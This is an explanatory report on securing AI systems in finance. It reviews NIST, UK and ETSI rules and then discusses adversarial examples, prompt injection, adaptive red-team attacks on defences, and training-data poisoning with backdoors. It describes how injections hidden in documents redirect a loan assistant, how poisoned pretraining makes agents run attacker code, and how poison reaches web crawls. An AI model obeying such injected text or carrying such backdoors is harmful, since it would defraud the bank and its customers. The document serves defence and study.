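Banks have their own sector rules. New York's financial regulator requires the companies it licenses to limit access to their systems and keep audit trails. In October 2024 it published guidance on how these duties apply to threats from AI, which it said added no new requirements. Like other conventional security rules, these barely cover how to test a model that may follow instructions contained in its input.

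### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is trying to fill that gap with "overlays", which select controls from SP 800-53 and explain how to apply them in a particular situation. Its January outline, NIST (2026), covers predictive AI and gives two examples, a model that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants' résumés. The résumé screener has the same exposure as the loan assistant, since strangers supply the documents.

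To build an overlay, NIST starts with the attacks in its own taxonomy and matches each to controls that could stop or limit it. It then works out which of these controls an organisation should already have, assuming it has implemented the baseline for moderate-impact systems. Finally, it adapts the controls to AI. For least privilege, the outline suggests giving every training pipeline, running model and monitoring agent its own account, with access only to specific data sets, model files and computing resources. The bank's scoring model could then read repayment histories but not send email. The outline also proposes controls on system partitioning, process isolation and event logging, but does not yet advise on how to apply them to AI.

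Some of the adaptations are less convincing. The outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as websites check forms for database commands. This works for databases because their commands follow a fixed grammar. An instruction to approve a loan can be an ordinary English sentence, so a program has no simple rule for telling it apart from the rest of a document. This problem matters less for the predictive models in the outline than it will for language models and agents, which later overlays are supposed to cover. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that NIST has also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents.

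NIST is behind schedule. It planned to publish the first two volumes as full drafts by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The page has a new title because an executive order of 29 September, announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The planned overlays still cover assistants, predictive models, agents and developers.

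A second project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), helps organisations set priorities. It applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each task, it gives every security outcome a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. For securing AI systems, it gives a 1 to traceable identities for those systems, least privilege and logging. It gives a 2 to limits on the networks an agent can access and restrictions on agents that run arbitrary code.

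The draft does suggest "Consider protecting logs from tampering", but only in the column on using AI for cyber defence, so a bank that read only the column on securing AI systems would miss it. Reproducibility gets even less attention. The tables on protective measures mention "repeatability" once, as an example of a performance consideration for developers. Both may change, since this was an early draft. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft.

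### The UK code and the standard based on it

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Because the code is voluntary, an organisation has to meet the requirements only if it wants to claim that it follows the code.

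In *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the government said it had written the code partly as the basis for an international standard and would update it to match that standard. ETSI, a European standards body that specialises in telecommunications, first published the standard as a technical specification in April 2025, then adopted a nearly identical text as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards.

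That deadline applied to the standards bodies, not to companies. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard. Following the standard does not create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act, although it could help a bank explain its security choices.

The table shows some of the main provisions in four areas.

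| Area | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Keep an inventory, control versions, and plan for recovery from attacks on AI | Be able to restore a known good state |
| Supply chain | Assess the risks of outside components, and re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Make sure that outside providers follow the standard |
| Testing | Test before release, and again before deployment | Use independent testers, and retest after major updates |
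| Monitoring | Log the actions of the system and its users | Analyse the logs, and track performance over time |

Developers who share model components "shall" also publish the components' hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes, so a bank can check that the file it downloaded is the one the developer released.

Several of the recommendations seem as important as the requirements. A bank could meet the monitoring requirement by logging everything, even if nobody read the logs. It could also comply by testing its loan assistant only once, before launch, even if the supplier later replaced the underlying model. The standard is unclear about changes to prompts. One provision says developers "shall" keep an audit trail that covers the management of prompts, but a later one says only that they "should" log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions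 that guide a model.

On robustness, ETSI says developers and operators "shall" ensure that systems are designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Nobody could promise this if it is read literally. ETSI also says that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls are in place, and it lets operators consider cost when they choose defences. In practice, the requirement is therefore closer to the "appropriate" level in EU law and leaves similar room for disagreement.

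The provisions on compartments are firmer. Developers "shall" keep separate environments for development and tuning, and enforce the separation with technical controls. An AI system "shall" receive only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. This would rule out giving the loan assistant an account that can email any customer's file to any address. ETSI includes no provision on reproducible results or on protecting logs from alteration.

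### How the rules compare

The table below covers only rules written for AI and leaves out general cybersecurity law, except where a note mentions it. "Voluntary" includes drafts and optional standards.

| Jurisdiction | Robustness | Reproducibility | Compartments | Tamper-resistant logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding from December 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent from the AI Act, though logging itself becomes binding |
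| UK | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Absent, though logging is voluntary |
| US federal government | Voluntary | Voluntary, in a passing mention | Voluntary | Voluntary, in a passing mention |
| California and New York | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| South Korea | Absent, though general risk duties are binding | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| China | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Absent, though general law requires network logs |

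California and New York look weaker in this comparison than they should because the security duty they impose, protecting unreleased weights, is not one of the four requirements.

The UK, ETSI and NIST documents all recommend restricting what an AI system can access, checking where its components came from, testing it and recording what it does. China's standard overlaps with them on supply chains, monitoring and separate environments. The Western texts draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The UK government based its code on guidelines that its National Cyber Security Centre published in 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners, and ETSI cites both those guidelines and NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

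Robustness is the only one of the four requirements that any AI-specific law in the table makes binding, and the EU's robustness duty does not apply yet. General security law covers part of the rest. For example, US agencies must already limit access and protect their audit records, and Chinese network operators must keep logs.

Reproducibility has no such support, so it is the requirement that is least often binding. One likely reason is that these texts start from lists of attacks, which would not include irreproducible results.

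## How are AI systems attacked through their inputs, and how well do defences hold?

Anyone who can upload a document to the bank's loan assistant can try to mislead it, without stealing a password or altering its training data. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2013, at first mostly on image classifiers, and that early work produced the exact definitions and the few mathematical guarantees that exist. Attacks on language models are cruder, since the attacker writes an instruction and hopes the model follows it. The newest models resist this much better than those of 2025, but in some settings a persistent attacker with a good method still succeeds most of the time.

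### Small changes that mislead a model

During training, developers measure a model's error with a loss function, a number that rises as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss when a model with weights θ receives the input x and the correct answer is y. To make an adversarial example, the attacker adds a change δ that raises the loss as much as possible within a size limit ε:

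maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit is there so that a person would still give the same answer for the altered input. Researchers measure the size ‖δ‖ in several ways. The ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. For small images, a common limit is an ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

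To find a good δ, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise if each number in the input went up slightly. The attacker then changes the input to raise the loss. Training uses the same calculus to lower the loss by changing the weights. The simplest attack moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and trim any change that exceeds ε. The default attack in *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, takes 100 steps of 2/255.

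Small changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose the bank checks scanned identity cards with a classifier that multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who moves each number by 0.03 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by less than 0.02, because most of the effects would cancel. Real neural networks are more complicated, but many respond to small input changes in a similar enough way for the attack to work. For the same reason, a classifier that handles blurry scans well may still fail against a deliberate attack.

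The gradient attack requires the model's weights, which not every attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers with full knowledge of the model from those who can only send it inputs. Some of those limited to inputs see the model's score for each possible answer, while others see only the final answer. A fraudster who uploads a forged card is normally in the weakest position because he learns only whether the bank accepted it. But if the bank adapted a model that anyone can download, he may have most of the weights. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn how it works.

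### Training against the attack

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, makes the attack part of the training process:

min<sub>θ</sub> average of [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, as described above, and the developer solves the minimisation outside them. In practice, the developer attacks each training image using the model's current weights, updates the weights so that the model handles the altered images better, and repeats this with new attacks. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation. Reusing a fixed set of attacks would take less computation, but Nasr and colleagues point out that models trained this way quickly fail against new attacks.

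*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defended models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, the attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. An ordinary model classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best 2019 model in the table reaches 59.53% under attack. As of May 2026, the highest figure was 73.71%, from a model published in 2024. The table contained no newer models, perhaps partly because many researchers have moved on to language models.

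So an attacker can make even the best model fail on about a quarter of these very simple images. The benchmark also excludes some defences, such as those that add randomness, because they often make gradients harder to use without making the model much more robust. Such a defence can score well until someone finds an attack that does not need the gradient.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On the CIFAR-10 test with the 8/255 limit, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was 8.5 points. If the bank's card check became 7.6 points less accurate, it would make 760 more mistakes among 10,000 honest applicants, and the bank might reasonably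 decide to catch forgeries in some other way.

Resistance to attacks also does not guarantee resistance to accidents. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog was an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help on average across the kinds of image corruption in their benchmark. Still, a provider cannot use a good result against attacks as evidence that it meets the AI Act's separate requirement on errors and faults.

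### A guarantee with a radius

A high robust accuracy shows only that the attacks in the test failed. Randomised smoothing goes further and gives a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the most common answer under this noise, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with an ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm below R can alter the answer, where

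R = (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. It gives about 1.28 for p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and about −1.28 for p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1. With σ = 0.5, the radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A change of length r moves the cloud by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the top answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − r/σ), while the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>) + r/σ). In the example, a change of 0.64 moves the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations, which brings both probabilities to 50%. With any smaller change, the top answer still wins, whatever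 method the attacker uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

However, the guarantee covers only small changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by about 3 steps out of 255. Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was provably correct on 49% of images for changes smaller than 0.5. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet picture of the usual size, a change of 0.5 would move each by only a third of a step. The best published figures have improved since 2019, but adding more noise, which can give a larger radius, still makes the images harder to classify.

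The guarantee also leaves out much of what would worry a bank. It ensures that the answer is stable but not that it is correct, so the classifier could reliably accept a forged card. Developers estimate p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> from a sample of noisy copies, so in practice the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty. It does not cover tampering with the training data or the model file, or changes that are large in ℓ<sub>2</sub> terms but look harmless to a person, such as rotating a photograph. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that some researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, while others have proved negative results about the method. No radius of this kind helps with a sentence hidden in a payslip, because adding a sentence is not a small change in any useful sense.

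### When the input is an instruction

In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a language model text that overrides or redirects its task. A direct injection comes from the user, as when an applicant uses the chat window to tell the bank's assistant to ignore its lending rules. An indirect injection, like the white text in the payslip, is often more dangerous because the person using the system may never see it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish both from jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content that the developer wants the model to refuse.

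Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the bank's rules, the applicant's question and the text of the payslip as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and use all of it to predict what comes next. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. A standard language model has no such separation. Developers can put markers around the payslip and train the model to give its contents less authority, which makes the model less likely to follow the hidden instruction but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

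Separating data from instructions is also hard because the assistant has to act on what documents contain. If a payslip shows that the applicant changed employers in March, the assistant should probably ask for the new contract. A fraudster can phrase a malicious request as similar routine information. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections were neither obviously harmful nor clearly attempts to override the user, so detectors could not flag them without also flagging many legitimate documents.

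OWASP, a software security non-profit, still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk for applications built on language models, although few incidents are known so far (Coker, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, August 2026). The number may be low because few agents yet have the authority to do serious damage, or because victims do not notice attacks.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

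Researchers have proposed many defences against injections and jailbreaks, and reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the tests were too easy. Many tests used only a fixed list of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. The team tried to break 12 published defences, each with an attack chosen for it.

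The researchers' automated attacks all follow a similar loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests changes and the program selects among them. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model itself with reinforcement learning to write better attacks. They also used gradients, which they found unreliable for text, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

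| Kind of defence | Example | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that repeats or emphasises the real task | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Training on known injections | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects injections | PIGuard | 71% |
| A second run with a different task, to expose hidden instructions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

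Adaptive attacks succeed far more often than fixed ones. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2% for a standard set of injections, compared with 96% for the adaptive attack. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not "forget" it, held attackers to success rates as low as 1% on the fixed set. It failed against injections that presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task. PIGuard did best in the table but still let through most attacks.

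These percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used each defence's own test where they could, and the tests differ in difficulty. The attackers also had favourable conditions. Against the detectors, for example, the search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a bank would never show an applicant. Nasr and colleagues say they allowed this because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for researchers, but a bank also cares how much effort an attack takes.

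On a selection of scenarios and defences, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Since 2025, however, an automated attacker has outperformed people in one test. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by competing against a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders for resisting it while still completing their original task. In a replica of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. A test that relies only on human attackers may now miss most of what a well-funded opponent could find.

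### One attempt or two hundred

Developers now use attackers like GPT-Red for adversarial training, in which a language model, rather than a gradient-based search, finds the attacks. This works well, at least against the attacks used in training. One type of direct injection that GPT-Red's predecessor discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

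Tests by other organisations are less reassuring. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, and it turns the best attacks into a benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Some succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

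On the resulting benchmark, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% when the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, it was 8.5%. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts. The two results for Astra are compatible, partly because the attacks differ and partly because the benchmark allows repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With p = 0.21%, that gives about 3% after 15 attempts and 34% after 200. Real attempts are not independent, since a good attacker learns from failures and some scenarios are much easier than others.

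Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, has the most detailed figures. On nearly the same benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models in the comparison, the best had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, but Fable 5.1 did much worse in coding tasks against Shade, an attacking program that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios.

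| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| The same, with injection detectors | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, without extra safeguards | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
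| Browsing, with all safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The detectors in the third row inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. The last column matters more to a company that mainly fears a single leak of customer data. The perfect browsing score is encouraging, but the researchers developed those attacks against an earlier model and then reused them, so the score is weaker evidence of how well the current safeguards would stop an attacker who adapts to them.

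The stronger version of Shade also succeeded more often against models that had looked safe. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. A buyer who had seen only the earlier result would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Anthropic says the coding figures should not be read as predictions, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking and making 200 attempts would increase their chance of being caught. A filter also passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 is more robust, though the filter may have removed the hardest cases. However, customers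 use the whole system, including the older model.

Results also vary by task and are hard to predict. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when the model used a graphical interface, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. For Fable 5.1, the more vulnerable setting depended on the attack. Shade succeeded far more often in coding than on the graphical interface, but on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time on the graphical interface and 0.3% of the time in coding. A bank therefore can't assume that a good score on coding tasks applies to an agent that reads payslips.

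### What a test can tell a regulator

Suppose a bank tells its supervisor that its loan assistant blocked 99% of 1,000 known injections. This shows that the assistant can handle old attacks, which is useful because unsophisticated fraudsters will copy them. It gives very little information about how the assistant would perform against a fraudster who adapts, as the results for MetaSecAlign and Claude Opus 5 show. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most researchers can do is try hard to break it and fail.

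A larger collection of old attacks does not solve this problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training agents on more collected attacks left them easier to hijack. A larger collection may repeat the same attack many times in slightly different words. A provider that advertises how many attacks it has tested should therefore also report how many were really different.

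A more useful test report would include what the attacker knew, how many attempts it had, whether it could learn from failures, and the success rate both per attempt and per scenario. The draft EU standard's testing clause already covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Inspectors should also ask how the testers decided whether an attack had worked. Automated graders are often language models, and Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable enough that they checked every successful attack by hand. Results also need a date, because each round of Gray Swan's competition can produce attacks that earlier tests did not include. The competition took place six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

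Partial defences are still useful. An attacker needs about ten attempts on average if 10% succeed, but about a thousand if 0.1% succeed. Each attempt on the loan assistant requires an application under a plausible identity, and a bank should notice the suspicious payslips long before it has received a thousand. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. A regulator could reasonably accept a system that attackers can break in principle if breaking it costs more than a fraudulent loan is worth.

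The argument that defences make attacks too expensive is weaker when each attempt costs little. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions. At a success rate of 0.1%, a million emails would still compromise about a thousand agents. Attackers may also be able to practise in private. OpenAI let GPT-Red refine its attacks on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. A fraudster who rents the same language model as the bank could also rehearse. He would have to guess the bank's own instructions and detectors, so some attacks would fail on the real system, but the bank would never see his hundreds of practice attempts.

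## How can tampered data or model files be prevented and detected?

Instead of putting a prompt injection in a payslip, a fraudster can change what the loan assistant learned or the documents in which it looks things up. This usually takes more preparation, because he needs access to the data or the model file, often long before the bank uses either. It can also be harder to notice. Hashes, digital signatures and records of origin can expose changes made to a file after a trustworthy publisher has released it, but they don't protect against data that was bad from the start.

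### From collection to retrieval

The assistant depends on data from several places. The language model's developer first pretrains the model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The developer, and perhaps the bank, then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or handles loan applications. The bank trains the separate scoring model on its own repayment records. While handling an application, the assistant looks up lending rules in a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents.

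| Stage | How someone could tamper with it |
|---|---|
| Collection of web text | Post text on pages that the developer's crawler will copy |
| Pre-trained model file | Upload an altered copy to a sharing site |
| Fine-tuning | Slip examples into a dataset that a contractor supplies |
| Training of the scoring model | Add false repayment histories to the bank's records |
| Retrieval store | Edit a lending rule, or add a document with hidden instructions |

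Some model file formats can contain program code that runs when a user loads the model. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries released in March 2026, recommends formats that store only the weights. It also notes that people continue to upload malicious files to popular sharing platforms. But a weights-only file can still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks in which the harmful behaviour emerges only after the buyer fine-tunes the model, so a bank that tested such a model on delivery would probably find nothing wrong.

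### Degradation, backdoors and planted documents

The crudest poisoning makes a model less accurate overall. A bank that tracks its scoring model's accuracy should notice the decline but may not know the cause, because accuracy also falls when the economy changes and old repayment records become less relevant. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies, suggests that a gradual decline is more likely to be natural drift and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but an insider could also cause a gradual decline by adding a few false records every month.

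A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. For example, a model might score most applicants normally but rate anyone who names a certain invented employer as safe. A routine accuracy test would miss this and other targeted poisoning.

A poisoned document in a retrieval store can change a model's answers without changing its weights. If someone edits the bank's lending rules to say that customers of a certain broker need no proof of income, the assistant may apply the false rule to the next application. Deleting the document stops this, whereas removing a backdoor may require retraining, but the bank still has to find the decisions that relied on the rule. If the document also contains hidden instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection as well.

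### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. If it were true, large models would be very hard to poison, because they train on so much text. The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

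The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents much more than on their percentage.

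Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results raise doubts about the NSA's suggestion that developers add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. The agencies limit this advice to cases with few poisoned samples, but 250 documents is already few, and the largest models were no harder to poison than the smallest despite training on over 20 times more clean data. Clean data may help more if it comes later in training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened.

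A trigger that makes a model produce gibberish would be a nuisance for a bank, but it would not get a fraudster's loan approved. The study did not test whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action, requires more poisoned documents. It also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the instruction and safety training that a commercial model later goes through.

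### Harmful backdoors and later training

Later work has partly answered both questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger. Another kind of trigger worked on only 10.5%. The clean training did not remove the backdoor, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

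However, 0.1% of this training data is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the less effective trigger, and the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That rate is worrying for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day, but it is too low to justify citing 250 documents as enough for a reliable harmful backdoor.

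An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this through public comment sections. They inserted text into saved copies of web pages, rather than posting anything, and ran the copies through the tools developers use to prepare data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.13%.

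At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Placing 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million pages. The route also matters, since text in online advertisements did not reach the training data.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues, who taught models to prefer one company to its rival, found the opposite after instruction training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The studies differ in the planted behaviour and the later training, and all the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

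Poison in the fine-tuning data seems easier to remove, as long as the rest of the data is clean. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned about 90 fine-tuning examples, enough for a trigger to produce harmful answers more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, reduced this to almost zero. But when the attacker also poisoned the preference data, the trigger worked again. With one training method, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect on the final model, but poisoning both succeeded. A bank that buys its fine-tuning examples and its preference data from different contractors should therefore test the final model as well as each dataset.

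### Recorded origin, hashes and signatures

Preventing this kind of tampering starts with knowing where the data came from. The NSA advises organisations to record each dataset's origin and every later change in a signed ledger that allows only new entries, much like a tamper-evident log. If a contractor's data turns out to be bad, the bank can then find every model trained on it.

Hashes show whether a file has changed. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images. When a website's registration lapses, anyone can buy the address and put up different images. The NSA estimates that an attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. To defend against this, the publisher can list a hash of each image so that users can discard any download that does not match.

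Hashes can't reveal tampering that happens before the publisher computes them. Wikipedia releases copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit an article just before the copy is made, leaving editors too little time to undo the change. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

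General web text is even harder to check because there is no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA suggests using a piece of information only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop someone who controls a few sites, but perhaps not someone who can post comments on 190,000 pages.

A hash is also only as trustworthy as the place where the user finds it, because an attacker who can replace a model file on a website may be able to replace the hash beside it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file. The NSA recommends that publishers sign original datasets and that whoever makes a later change signs the new version. If the training database fails its check, the organisation should stop the training run and look for the change.

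If nobody has stolen the signing key, a valid signature proves who supplied a file and that it has not changed since it was signed, but not that its content is benign. NCSC-NZ likewise notes that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication. If a contractor's employee poisons a dataset before the contractor signs it, the bank's check will still succeed. The check will also succeed for a signed model whose developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages.

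The NSA therefore also wants suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. This certification wouldn't cover compromised data that the supplier had missed, but a bank could at least ask how the supplier checked.

### Bills of materials

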